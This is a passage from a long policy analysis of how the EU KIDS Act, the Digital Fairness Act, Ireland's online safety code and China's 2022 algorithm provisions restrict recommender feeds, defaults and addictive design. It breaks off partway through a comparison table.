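Neither definition mentions follows or likes. A follow is close to a request for more from an account, so it probably counts as explicit. Likes are harder to classify. Eurochild, a children's rights network, wants feeds to use only explicit signals and counts liking and sharing among them. A like is a deliberate tap, but that may not be enough to make it explicit. Opening a video is also deliberate, yet the Knight-Georgetown Institute classes clicks as implicit, and the guidelines treat click-through rates the same way.

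Under the guidelines, a minor's recommendations should also not depend on data about what she does off the platform, or on behavioural data so extensive that they capture all or most of what she does on it. X's current design, in which the model learns relevance only from the sequence of a user's past engagements, would be difficult to reconcile with the limit on on-platform data.

Under the guidelines, minors should be able to reset their recommended feeds "completely and permanently". The platform would have to erase the history behind the recommendations as well as any list of interests, because otherwise the model would soon infer the same interests again. The guidelines do not specify whether a reset should also clear the accounts a minor follows. If it does not, and earlier recommendations led the minor to those accounts, part of the old feed would remain.

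### The recommender rules in Article 10

Article 10 of the proposal covers recommender systems. According to Rijo (2026), in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*, it forbids designs that exploit a minor's vulnerability or attention, and requires platforms to evaluate their systems by quality, safety and mental health outcomes. It also imposes four more specific duties:

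- Platforms must give priority and primary weight to preferences that users state explicitly.
- They must disable by default any recommendation driven by implicit signals from a minor's behaviour.
- They must not rely on personal data collected outside the service.
- They must not expose minors to suggested content that puts their privacy, safety or security at risk, including content that is risky because they encounter it repeatedly.

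The Act's effect depends largely on the words "by default". If a 16-year-old can turn watch time back on in her settings, the Act does not ban that type of signal and only requires it to be off by default. The phrase "primary weight" also suggests that implicit signals may be allowed, since explicit preferences can only come first if something else also counts, although that could be a video's overall popularity. Rijo describes the Act as stripping implicit signals out of minors' feeds, which fits a stricter reading.

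If minors had such a switch, platforms would have a commercial reason to encourage them to use it. The 2025 guidelines address this problem for settings in general. They recommend that platforms present the options neutrally, warn minors about the consequences of a change, let them make the change for one session only and make it easy to reverse.

"Primary weight" also needs a definition that engineers cannot meet just by giving implicit signals low weights. In the earlier example of recipes and crash clips, watch time had a low weight but still put the crash clips first. A regulator would therefore have to measure how much each signal changes the order of the feed.

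It is unclear whether Article 10 lets a platform use implicit signals to protect minors. To avoid showing a girl too many dieting videos, a platform has to record what it has shown her, and that record reveals nothing about her preferences. But it might also want to show her fewer if she lingers on them. Article 10 restricts recommendations driven by implicit signals, so using her lingering to withhold a video may fall outside the restriction. Under the guidelines, a platform could defend this use as in her best interests. An explicit safety exemption, limited to decisions to show less of something, would remove the doubt.

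The Commission combines a limit on signals with a limit on repetition, which avoids choosing between the two remedies it might impose on TikTok. The limit on repetition would give some protection even to a teenager who follows thirty dieting accounts, but it requires judgments about content. The guidelines give unrealistic beauty standards, dieting and the glorification of mental health problems as examples.

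### A feed built from explicit signals

Suppose a 16-year-old uses a short-video app with implicit signals turned off. She follows eight cooking accounts and has chosen cooking and cycling as topics. One evening she watches 200 videos, follows one more account and clicks "not interested" on three clips of kitchen accidents.

The app can show her new videos from the nine accounts, and cooking and cycling videos from strangers. It can also guess that she would like bread baking because many people who follow similar accounts also follow bakers. Her three clicks can lead it to show fewer accident clips of any kind, which the guidelines encourage. New York's law would not allow most of this without a parent's consent, since following an account lets the app show only that account's posts. She therefore has many more chances to discover new subjects than she would under New York's law.

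All these guesses are still profiling. LaCasse, in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*, lists "profiling-based recommender feeds" among the features the Act would ban, but Article 10, as Rijo describes it, is narrower and would allow them. A very large platform would therefore still have to offer her the separate feed that Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires.

The app cannot learn from her replaying videos of cycling crashes or abandoning long recipe videos. When she gives no feedback on a video, the app cannot tell whether she enjoyed it or had put the phone down.

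The recommender might still learn something similar from other people. If adults who follow the same cooking accounts as she does usually finish videos of knife tricks, a model trained on their watch time could recommend knife tricks to her. According to Rijo, Article 10 concerns signals from a minor's behaviour, so it may not prevent this. Her feed would then reflect what holds other people's attention, even though nobody had measured hers. To close that gap, lawmakers would have to require a separate model for minors, trained without watch time.

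### Turning watch time into clicks

The 16-year-old made four deliberate choices that evening, and watch time would have given the platform another 200 observations. If the platform wants the missing information, it can ask her for more clicks. The table uses the same hypothetical evening.

| Design of the feed | Signals from 200 videos |
|---|---|
| Her own choices plus watch time | 4 + 200 = 204 |
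| Her own choices only | 4 |
| Her own choices plus a "More like this?" prompt after every fifth video, which she answers four times out of five | 4 + 32 = 36 |
| Her own choices plus a compulsory thumbs up or down before each next video | 4 + 200 = 204 |

If a platform requires a thumbs up or down before it shows the next video, it gets as many signals as it did from watch time, and each is nominally explicit. But someone who taps only to reach the next video is not expressing a considered preference. The guidelines give two grounds for objecting, since they describe the selection of topics as "deliberative", which a reflexive tap is not, and advise against collecting behavioural data on most of what a minor does. If lawmakers want to prevent this kind of evasion, the Act will need similar limits that are binding.

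A less obvious method would be to show the prompt only after videos she has watched to the end. The platform would then learn from a "yes" that she had finished the video and wanted more. It could also treat an ignored prompt as a "no", which would make her silence an implicit signal.

Banning prompts would be a mistake, because good explicit feeds need them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute recommends collecting data through surveys and "show me more/less" tools, and under the guidelines platforms should regularly invite minors to choose topics. Asking a minor each week which videos she was glad to have seen could give the platform information that it cannot get from watch time. Prompts are worrying only if she loses something by ignoring them or if their timing depends on what she has just watched.

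Someone would need to inspect the software to find out which kind a platform uses. LaCasse reports that the Act would require platforms to submit compliance plans to the Commission and have new products or services audited independently. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen describes this as reversing the burden of proof, so that platforms must show they are safe by design. But these audits may miss problems, as Meta's auditors under the Digital Services Act approved a feed switch that kept resetting itself. To detect disguised watch time, auditors would need logs showing when each prompt appears and how the model uses the answer.

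### Addictive design and age limits

Under Article 9, which covers the rest of the app, social media and video-sharing platforms may not be designed or operated in ways "intended or likely" to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*). The article lists autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications meant to draw minors back, rewards for posting or livestreaming, and features that penalise users who do not return regularly. The KIDS Act and another recent proposal, the Digital Fairness Act, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026, *From Buzzword to Legal Category*).

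Because of the word "or", a regulator could act under Article 9 on a design that is likely to encourage excessive use, whatever the company intended. That could make Article 9 easier to enforce than California's AB 1709, if California courts require proof of intent. A feed made entirely of posts from followed accounts would satisfy Article 10 but could still breach Article 9 if it never paused.

The Act's age limits have attracted most of the attention. Children would need to be 15 to open their own account on a service with any of five risky features, including a recommender based on profiling. Parents could set up a restricted account for a child of 13 or 14, with a limit of one hour a day that they could shorten but not extend. Children under 13 could not have accounts, although video services made for young children could admit them through a parent's account, with recommendations turned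 off. Dreyer points out that every platform with a large audience has at least one of the five features. He adds that the age limit would not apply to people who watch without an account, as they can on YouTube.

### Adults who do not prove their age

The design duties, including Articles 9 and 10, apply to every user unless the platform has established through age assurance that the user is over 18. An adult who skips the check would therefore get the same feed as a 16-year-old, and the platform could use her watch time to choose recommendations only after she proved her age. The loss is modest, since this feed still recommends new material.

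The account rule could burden adults more. Platforms would have six months from the date the Act applies to establish whether existing account holders are under 15, and would have to disable accounts whose holders' age they could not establish. They could skip the check if they were highly confident that someone was old enough, and Dreyer gives the date the account was opened and stored credit card details as possible grounds. An adult who joined in 2008 would probably notice no change, but one of the same age who joined last year and has never entered a card might have to verify their age or lose their account. New York's law is less burdensome here, because adults who are content with posts from accounts they follow need no check.

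Meineck (2026), in *EU-Kommission will Netz mit Alterskontrollen zupflastern*, published a draft of the Act the day before its release and objected that people would face age checks on many social networks, video platforms, apps and games. Adults who set up an account for a child would also have to prove that they have custody. CCIA Europe, a technology lobby group quoted by LaCasse, shares NetChoice's worry about data theft and adds that records linking children with their parents could also be stolen. The European Consumer Organisation agrees that children need better protection but says that age verification "is not a silver bullet".

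The Commission's answer is an open-source age verification tool, due by the end of 2026, which it says will preserve privacy. Platforms that integrate it would have one accepted way to check ages. The tool would do more to reduce the risk of each company building its own store of passport data than to address Meineck's complaint about how many services would have to check ages.

In Euronews' *The EU KIDS Act* (2026), the lawyer Peter Caddock warns that the Act could impose new obligations on companies whose services are not aimed at children. The proposal exempts non-profit encyclopaedias, educational and scientific repositories, open-source platforms and public authorities' services. Messaging services also fall outside the rules for social networks, which Dreyer finds notable because much of the risk from unwanted contact arises there.

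### Overlap with other EU laws

CCIA Europe also argues that the Act duplicates existing law and that the resulting confusion would weaken protection. The laws do overlap, and Galissaire notes that a single product or feature could fall under the Digital Services Act, the KIDS Act, the AI Act and consumer law, with different authorities responsible for each. The proposal calls for those authorities to coordinate, and it gives existing regulators new powers instead of creating another body. Breaches could cost a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue, the same ceiling as under the Digital Services Act.

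An advantage of duplication is that TikTok and Meta would find it much harder to dispute an article that names implicit signals than a general duty to reduce risk. A specific rule is also easier for platforms to plan for than a vague duty explained in more than 60 pages of guidelines. The Commission had planned to evaluate those guidelines during 2026, according to its reply to Parliament (European Commission (2026)), so they may change before the Act passes.

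### Parliament and Council

At the start of December 2026, the Act was still a proposal. Under the ordinary legislative procedure, it becomes law only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, agree on a text. Public feedback closed on 26 November, and the Commission will summarise the responses for both institutions, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*. Eurochild has welcomed the Act as a necessary step. In *Europäische Union*, a set of statements collected by Germany's Science Media Center, Margraf, Brandhorst and colleagues (2026) support the approach but question whether it can work in practice.

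Parliament has already asked for stricter rules in some respects, in a resolution of 26 November 2025 that does not bind the Commission or the Council (European Parliament, *Protection of minors online*, 2025). Members proposed a minimum age of 16 for social media, with parental consent from 13, according to the European Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) reports that the committee that prepared the resolution had called for a ban on engagement-based recommenders for minors and strict limits on profiling them. If Parliament holds to the committee's view, it could press to remove the words "by default" from Article 10, which would prevent a 16-year-old from choosing to have recommendations based on watch time.

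## Off by default for everyone in Ireland's draft code and the Digital Fairness Act

Ireland's media regulator and the European Commission both considered keeping certain features off by default for adults as well as children, but dropped the idea. Ireland's draft code of December 2023 would have kept recommender systems based on profiling off by default. While preparing the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law it proposed on 11 November 2026, the Commission considered a similar default for features that maximise attention. The proposal instead lets adults turn these features off.

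### Ireland's draft Online Safety Code

Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, wrote the Online Safety Code for video-sharing platforms based in Ireland. TikTok, Meta and Google all have their European headquarters there, so the code could affect users far beyond the country. The draft proposed that recommender systems based on profiling be off by default. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights group, campaigned for the measure.

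Ireland's final code, adopted in October 2024, does not include the draft's off-by-default measure. The regulator left recommender systems to the Digital Services Act (DSA), which already covers them. This reason has some legal force, because the DSA is meant to give platforms the same rules in every member state, which limits what one country can add. But unlike the Irish draft, the DSA lets platforms keep the profiled feed as the default, so users who never open the settings still receive it.

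### The argument for a ban under the AI Act

The ICCL also tried to limit recommender systems through the EU's AI Act. The Act's short list of banned practices includes AI systems that manipulate people or exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social and economic situation. These two bans apply only if the system distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

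In *Submission on the Prohibitions under the EU AI Act*, Shrishak (2024) argued on behalf of the ICCL that the bans should cover behavioural advertising and recommender systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. The submission responded to the Commission's consultation on how to interpret the bans, and relied partly on the companies' own research. TikTok concluded from internal studies that its system interferes with sleep, work and school, and its executives said that it performed better the younger the user was. According to an internal Facebook document from 2016, the company's recommendation tools accounted for 64 per cent of all joins to extremist groups.

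The TikTok evidence comes closer to meeting the legal test because it describes both a harm and a link with age. A regulator would still have to show that the harm was significant and that the system exploited young users' vulnerability. The Facebook figure shows how people reached extremist groups, but not how many would have found them anyway. It also concerns joining groups, not the order of posts in a feed.

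The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the AI Act's bans did not treat recommender systems in general as prohibited, so anyone who wants to use the Act against a feed has to prove a case against that particular system. A successful case would restrict people more than the Irish measure, because even adults who understand the risks and want to use the system could not. An off-by-default rule lets those adults turn the system on, and lawmakers can justify it without proving that each feed causes significant harm.

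### What Article 17 requires

The Digital Fairness Act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's general law on unfair treatment of consumers by businesses. According to the explanatory memorandum in the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the directive predates the "data and attention economy". The new law would cover any business that targets consumers in the EU, wherever it is based, so mobile games and streaming services would have to comply as well as social media platforms.

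Rules on unfair commercial practices protect consumers' "transactional decisions", such as whether to buy something. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that Article 3(3) would make clear that continuing to use a service is also a transactional decision. They say this clarification had already emerged in the interpretation of the directive. A regulator could then challenge a design that keeps people on an app for an extra hour, even if the company argues that the rules do not apply because users spent no money.

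Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. Its examples include autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). A streak counts the consecutive days someone has used a service and resets to zero if they miss one. Services would have to let users disable features "designed, or reasonably foreseen, to encourage compulsive use", according to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026). As under Article 9 of the KIDS Act, a regulator would not have to prove intent.

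Breaking this rule would automatically be an unfair commercial practice, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. The Commission could investigate widespread violations itself and fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover.

### Whether the switch covers recommendations

Domínguez de Olazábal's examples of features covered by Article 17 do not include personalised recommendation, so the switch may not affect the behavioural feedback loop at all. The Commission had considered going further in early 2025, when the measures under discussion included letting users opt out of algorithm-driven recommendations and turning engagement features off by default, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbyists. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished the group's account, which describes lobbying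 against the Act.

The best argument for including recommendations is the wording of the general standard. The Commission has already named TikTok's recommender system as one of the app's addictive features. If the Commission is right about the system's effects, TikTok would struggle to argue that it could not foresee them.

The structure of the Commission's recent proposals suggests the opposite. The KIDS Act deals with autoplay and endless feeds in one article and recommender systems in another, so the Commission appears to treat them as separate problems. The Digital Fairness Act's rules on profiling in Articles 12 and 13 concern advertising and prices, and they are narrow. A business may not use profiling to target advertisements at people it knows with reasonable certainty to be minors, or target advertisements using profiling based on sensitive data, such as health information. The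 EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the impact assessment's preferred option included a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, which does not appear in Article 12.

Sibony and colleagues also note that Article 17 lets the Commission update the law through delegated acts, which are rules it can adopt without a new law. If the article does not cover recommender systems at first, the Commission might be able to add them later. Parliament and the Council could avoid the uncertainty by either naming recommender systems in the text or excluding them.

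Suppose the cooking enthusiast from the earlier example turns off autoplay and endless scrolling. The app now stops after each video until she taps for another, which gives her more chances to leave. But the recommender still chooses the next video based on her watch time, so it may well be a crash clip. To change that, she would also need a switch for personalised recommendation. The DSA already requires the largest platforms to provide one, so including recommendations in Article 17 would mainly help users of smaller platforms and of services outside the DSA's rules, such as streaming services that choose their own catalogue.

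The table compares the position of an adult who never changes a setting.

| Rule | Feature | Setting the adult receives | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland's draft code, 2023 | Recommendations based on profiling | Off | Dropped |
| DSA, Article 38 | Recommendations based on profiling, on very large platforms | On, if the platform chooses | In force |
| Digital Fairness Act, option in the impact assessment | Features that maximise attention | Off | Rejected |
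| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 | Features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay | On, if the service chooses | Proposed |

### Why the Commission rejected off by default

In its impact assessment, which compared policy options, the Commission considered requiring services to turn off attention-maximising features by default for everyone. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission rejected this option partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience.

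The concern about business models is weak if it is only that companies would lose money. A service that sells advertising earns less when people stop watching videos they did not want to watch, and that loss is a sign that the rule is working. The concern is more persuasive if the rule would also end a lot of viewing that people value, because the service might then charge a fee or show more advertisements to recover the lost revenue. *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), a report by the Brussels think tank CERRE, similarly argues that the Act has to balance competitiveness with a high level of consumer protection and a single digital market.

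The impact assessment estimates that the proposed measures could prevent €13.7 billion in harm to consumers each year, including the value of lost time. That is about €30 for each of the EU's roughly 450 million people. The estimate covers the measures together, including rules on subscriptions and manipulative design, so it does not show how much harm an off switch alone would prevent or how much more a different default would have prevented.

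Any estimate of lost time also depends on which hours count as lost and what an hour is worth. Suppose autoplay adds 30 hours a year to someone's viewing and she regrets ten of them. If an hour is worth €5, her loss is €50. An economist who counted all 30 hours would put it at €150, and one who thought people watch only what they want would put it at zero. The same disagreement divides supporters and opponents of off by default.

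Domínguez de Olazábal answers the concern about consumer experience with a result from the Commission's consultation. Among respondents who supported EU action on addictive design, 58 per cent wanted consumers to opt in to such features. This does not show that most consumers want to opt in, because people choose whether to answer a consultation and the figure leaves out those who opposed EU action. If, hypothetically, 80 per cent of all respondents had supported action, the supporters who favoured opting in would have made up about 46 per cent of the total. The result does show that the off switch was not the first choice of most respondents who wanted the Commission to act.

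The Commission's reasoning is also hard to reconcile with the KIDS Act, which it proposed two months earlier. That act would also change the default feed of adults who have not confirmed their age. The Commission was evidently willing to disrupt adults' feeds to protect children, and an age check is more intrusive than clicking a button to turn on a feature.

### How much defaults matter

Defaults have a large effect on what people choose. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. If half of a group would opt in to something, an effect of that size would mean that about three-quarters would keep it if they had to opt out. The effect varied widely between studies and tended to be stronger for consumer decisions than for environmental ones.

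X's default feed is popular, and few TikTok users use its word filter. Both facts fit this pattern, but they could also mean that users are satisfied, so they are weaker evidence than the experiments in the 2019 analysis.

A strong default effect makes the choice of default important, but does not show which one is better. Imagine 100 users, of whom 60 would rather have autoplay off and 40 would rather have it on. Only 5 per cent of each group ever change the setting. With an off switch, three of the 60 turn autoplay off and 57 are left with a feature they do not want. With autoplay off by default, two of the 40 turn it on and 38 go without a feature they would like. In general, if u is the share of users who would prefer the feature off and s is the share who change settings, the two rules leave the following shares with the wrong setting:

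Off switch: u × (1 − s)

Off by default: (1 − u) × (1 − s)

Judged by how many users get the setting they prefer, off by default is better only if more than half would prefer the feature off. But that count doesn't measure how much the wrong default harms each user. Someone who misses autoplay has to tap the screen between videos, while someone who cannot stop watching may lose an hour of sleep. That difference could justify off by default even if most people like autoplay.

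The two groups also probably differ in how likely they are to change the setting. When autoplay is on by default, compulsive users may be the least likely to look for a switch, and the company has no commercial reason to mention it. If autoplay were off by default, the company would have a commercial reason to remind people that they could turn it on. Suppose 40 per cent of those who wanted autoplay turned it on after a reminder. Then 16 of the 40 would have it and 24 would go without.

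Reminders would also persuade some people who would be better off without the feature. *When Nudges Fail: Slippery Defaults* (Willis, 2013) describes how this happened with bank overdrafts. US rules require banks to get customers' consent before charging overdraft fees on cash machine withdrawals and one-off debit card payments. Banks profit from these fees, so they marketed overdrafts heavily, and many of the customers who overdrew most often agreed to pay. A social media company would have a similar incentive to persuade its heaviest users to turn the feature back on. Turning autoplay off by default would probably reduce its use a great deal among people who do not care much about it, but less among the people lawmakers are most concerned about.

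### The comparison with cookie banners

European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of digital rights groups, wanted the Act to require explicit consent for features that demand a lot of attention or data, including "algorithmic engagement". EDRi wrote in its consultation response, *A fair digital future at risk*, that people "should never have to 'opt out' of exploitation". Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at EDRi, fears that the off switch will repeat the failure of cookie consent. Companies would provide confusing settings, and industry would use users' frustration to argue for weakening the law. Ströbele Romero (2026) likewise warns in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* that one of the Act's rules could become the new cookie banner.

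Experience with cookies is at least as much a warning about opt-in rules as about opt-out ones, so the comparison does not entirely support EDRi's position. EU law generally requires websites to get consent before they use tracking cookies, so tracking is supposed to be off by default, and companies show banners because they want people to say yes. A rule that required consent for autoplay, streaks and personalised recommendations could likewise lead every app to ask for it, whereas an off switch in a settings menu needs no banner.

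EDRi can reply that cookie consent failed because companies made it much easier to accept than to refuse, and that the law should stop them from doing so. But its position paper, *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), argues that systems built around profiling and optimisation undermine meaningful consent, which makes it harder to rely on consent as the remedy. The paper also calls for a duty of fairness that would apply to companies whatever their users had agreed to.

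The Act already includes some protections that cookie consent lacked. Domínguez de Olazábal welcomes its blacklist of ten deceptive practices, which include repeatedly trying to make people reverse a decision and deliberately making it complicated to refuse. Article 29 also forbids interface designs that undermine the new rules. An app would probably break the law if it asked users every evening to turn autoplay back on, or if it quietly reset the switch, as Meta's apps did with the feed choice in the Dutch case.

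These protections make the off switch more useful than EDRi's comparison suggests, but they also weaken the Commission's case against off by default. If companies may ask only once about each feature and must make "no" as easy as "yes", opting in need not spoil the consumer experience. Questions from many services would still be a nuisance, but a much smaller one than cookie banners.

Domínguez de Olazábal also warns that some of the features in Article 17 might already be unlawful under the Act's general bans on manipulative design and unfair practices, and that a company could cite its off switch as a defence. Lawmakers could prevent this by adding a sentence saying that providing the switch does not make an otherwise unfair feature lawful.

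### Objections from both sides

Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission during its consultation that existing EU law already addresses the harms in question, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. The Irish regulator had relied on a similar argument when it left recommender systems to the DSA. The argument is partly right, because Article 25 of the DSA prohibits manipulative design. But that article applies only to online platforms and excludes practices covered by the directive on unfair commercial practices or by data protection law, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out. The existing rules also set no default for autoplay.

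Some opponents reject the whole category of addictive design, including the technology policy think tank ITIF (2026), which says the category has no clinical basis. Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, complains instead that the Act is too lenient on addictive mechanisms and personalised advertising.

Parliament and the Council had not taken positions on the proposal by mid-November 2026. They could restore the rejected default or require each service to ask new users once, with neither answer preselected. As proposed, the Act would apply 12 months after it enters into force, which the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers short for a law that requires businesses across the EU to redesign their interfaces.

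## China's 2022 rules on algorithmic recommendation

On 1 March 2022, China began requiring platforms to let users turn off personalised recommendations, more than a year before the EU made the largest platforms offer a feed without profiling. Users can also delete the labels a platform uses to describe their interests. But the same rules require platforms to promote material that fits official values. The government enforces both kinds of duty through the same inspections and campaigns, so the rules shift some control over feeds from companies to the state.

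Four government bodies issued the rules, known as the Provisions, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, coordinates their enforcement. According to DigiChina's translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), they cover software that generates content, personalises recommendations, ranks items, filters search results or dispatches work. They apply to shops, map apps and delivery services as well as social media platforms, with no exemption for small companies.

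### The off switch and the right to delete labels

Article 17 requires a company to offer users either recommendations that do not target their "individual characteristics" or a convenient switch that turns algorithmic recommendation off. The Provisions appear to count ranking by popularity as algorithmic recommendation, so on a literal reading the switch would also remove a list of trending videos, while the first option would leave it in place. Under either option, the company must apply the user's choice immediately.

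The Provisions do not define "individual characteristics" or distinguish what a user chooses from what a platform infers. Pausing over a video presumably reveals such a characteristic, but it is unclear whether following a cooking account does.

Article 17 also requires platforms to let users choose or delete the labels used to recommend content to them. *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, CSIS's translation of a March 2022 article by the IT specialist Xiong Jie, gives the example of a company labelling someone a "fad follower" because of her phone model or shopping list. Deleting labels gives users more precise control than turning recommendations off. The cooking enthusiast from the earlier example could delete "car crashes" and keep "baking".

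Deleting a label should make the crash clips rarer if the recommender uses her labels to choose videos. But if it predicts her reactions directly from her viewing history, as X's does, the deletion may change nothing unless the platform also erases the history, which Article 17 does not require.

*“清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考*, a compliance guide by the lawyer Cai, separates two kinds of label. Platforms that offer a ready-made list of interests must let users skip the list and see and manage the labels that apply to them. For platforms that build a profile from behaviour and identity data, Cai turns to data protection law, which requires them to have a clear purpose, get the user's consent, collect only the data they need and let people refuse. On this reading, users get the finest control over interests they picked themselves and can mainly accept or refuse an inferred profile as a whole, even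 though they have more reason to want control over inferred interests.

### Addiction and minors

Article 8 forbids models that lead users of any age into addiction or excessive spending. But it sets no measure of addiction, such as hours of use or failed attempts to stop, so a company cannot easily tell whether its feed complies. The Provisions also encourage platforms to remove duplicates and spread out similar items, as TikTok's "dispersion" software is meant to do.

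Article 18 forbids platforms to use recommendations to lead minors into online addiction or to show them material that could encourage unsafe conduct or otherwise harm them. It also requires platforms to develop versions suited to minors. It does not ban behavioural feeds, require parental consent or require personalisation to be off by default. A 14-year-old can therefore receive a feed based on watch time if its content is suitable and the feed does not lead her into addiction. California's AB 1709, by contrast, bans the personalised feed but lets the company decide which videos a child can see.

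### What users find in the apps

By mid-March 2022, Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok), WeChat, Taobao, Baidu, Weibo and Xiaohongshu had all added a switch to turn off personalised recommendations, according to Pandaily's *Some Chinese Apps Allow Users to Easily Close “Personalize Recommendations”*. Most apps placed it deep in their settings. Xiong needed some time to find it in several major apps, even though he knew what he was looking for. In *Regulation on algorithms must have teeth*, an opinion piece in the state-run China Daily, Li (2022) complained that companies were hiding the switch because they did not want to hand over control.

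*高德算法原理说明*, the map app Amap's explanation of its algorithms, gives the path to its opt-out switch ("My", "Settings", "About Amap", then "Privacy settings"). Users who cannot find it can ask customer service. The page also lists each algorithm's government registration number and explains that the model adjusts its recommendations in real time to what users do. This is more than many apps disclose elsewhere, though few users will read it.

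Turning personalisation off can also make an app worse. When Xiong turned it off on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, the page of selected posts showed him at most three new items a day. It repeated old answers and sometimes displayed the same one twice, although Zhihu could have filled the page from its list of popular posts. He suspected the company of deliberately making the feed dull so that people would turn personalisation back on. But the Provisions had only just taken effect, so the feature may instead have been unfinished.

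Chinese apps were already penalising users who refused consent before the 2022 rules. *Before and after China's new Data Laws* (Kollnig, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared versions of 634 iPhone apps from early 2020 and late 2021, before and after a new data protection law. Many more of the later versions asked for consent, but they often forced users to leave the app if they declined.

By 2025 Douyin users could turn off personalised recommendations with one click. Article 17 does not require a user's choice to last, and there seems to be no published test of whether Douyin's setting later switches back on, as Meta's did in the Netherlands.

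There also seems to be no public figure for how many people use the switch. *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin’s Personalized Recommendation Algorithm* (Gao, Lyu and Meng, May 2025) is the registration for a trial with 1,200 Douyin users, designed to test what might persuade them to turn personalisation off. The researchers planned to tell one group that doing so can reduce overuse and another that it can widen their sources of information, then swap the messages a week later. A third group would read something irrelevant. Participants would send screenshots of the setting, so the researchers would not have to rely on self-reports, and surveys would ask those who turned personalisation back on why they did so. The registration contains no results.

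In *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage* (2022), Gao et al. asked one group to log out of their accounts, which stopped the algorithm from personalising the feed, and another to give up Douyin altogether. After four weeks, the logged-out group used Douyin less than the control group and reported working or studying more efficiently, according to *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022). Those who had given up the app went back to using it about as much as the control group. Neither group's political opinions became more or less polarised. Logging out also removes the other functions of a user's account, so the switch could have a smaller effect.

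Wang, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Personalized Content Recommendation Close on Continuous Use Intention*, followed 53 experienced social media users for three days after personalisation stopped. The users found the content worse and more repetitive, felt anxious and worn out, and were less willing to keep using the apps. Wang and colleagues recommend several levels of personalisation instead of a single switch, partly to avoid what they call "abstinence reactions". The study was too small and too short to separate such reactions from ordinary annoyance at a poor feed, which would be justified if companies let the alternative feed deteriorate, as Xiong suspected.

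### Campaigns and penalties

The fines in the Provisions are small. A company that breaks Article 8 or Article 17 first receives a warning and a deadline to comply. It faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan only if it refuses or the case is serious. The maximum is about $14,000, less than a third of what California can demand for a single child under AB 1709. But Chinese authorities can also order a platform to suspend updates, which would cost a large platform far more than the fine.

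In practice, the CAC works mainly through campaigns, in which it tells companies to correct a list of problems and then inspects the companies. Its first campaign under the Provisions, in 2022, focused on large platforms with a strong influence on public opinion, according to DigiChina's *Notice on Conducting the ‘Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms’ Special Action*.

A second campaign, announced in November 2024, targeted narrow, repetitive feeds, which Chinese officials call "information cocoons". It also covered manipulated trending lists, unfair pricing and the treatment of delivery workers. According to The Standard's *China launches campaign to enhance governance over algorithm issues*, companies had until 31 December to inspect themselves, the authorities checked the results in January, and a final assessment was due by 14 February 2025.

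The campaign's checklist, which Cai describes, closed some of the gaps in Article 17. Turning personalisation off must not interfere with normal use of the app, which would rule out a feed as bare as the one Xiong found. Platforms may not keep asking users through pop-ups to turn it back on. When a user clicks "not interested", the platform must show similar material less often. Platforms must also have a system for preventing addiction, with records that inspectors can examine.

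Companies responded quickly. In March 2025 Douyin opened a website explaining how its algorithm predicts behaviour (TechNode, 2025). It then let users review what they had recently watched and adjust their preferences, and Xiaohongshu added an "Explore More" button. But a CAC official admitted in May that some of the new features did not work well and that recommended content was still of low quality, as Dou (2025) reports in *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down*. An official has little reason to exaggerate the failures of his own agency's campaign, so the admission is fairly good evidence that the tools had a limited effect.

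In September 2025 the authorities penalised Weibo and the video platform Kuaishou, complaining that celebrity gossip and trivial topics filled their trending lists (Luo and Li, 2025, *Platforms punished for lack of oversight*). They warned both platforms, set a deadline for improvement and held individual staff to account. The platforms had failed to keep out lawful material that the regulator considered worthless. The case had little to do with compulsive use or with hiding the option to turn off recommendations.

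In July 2026 the CAC published a new draft of its general measures on internet services. Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026) summarises the draft's 94 articles, which would bar companies from forcing people to use AI-based services and ban the use of algorithms to disturb public opinion online or evade supervision. A draft regulation on protecting minors online followed in September, according to China Daily's *Draft regulation aims to shield minors online* (2026).

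### Two sets of duties in one law

The Provisions often deal with the same subject twice, once to protect users and once to serve the state.

| Subject | Protection for users | Duty to the state |
|---|---|---|
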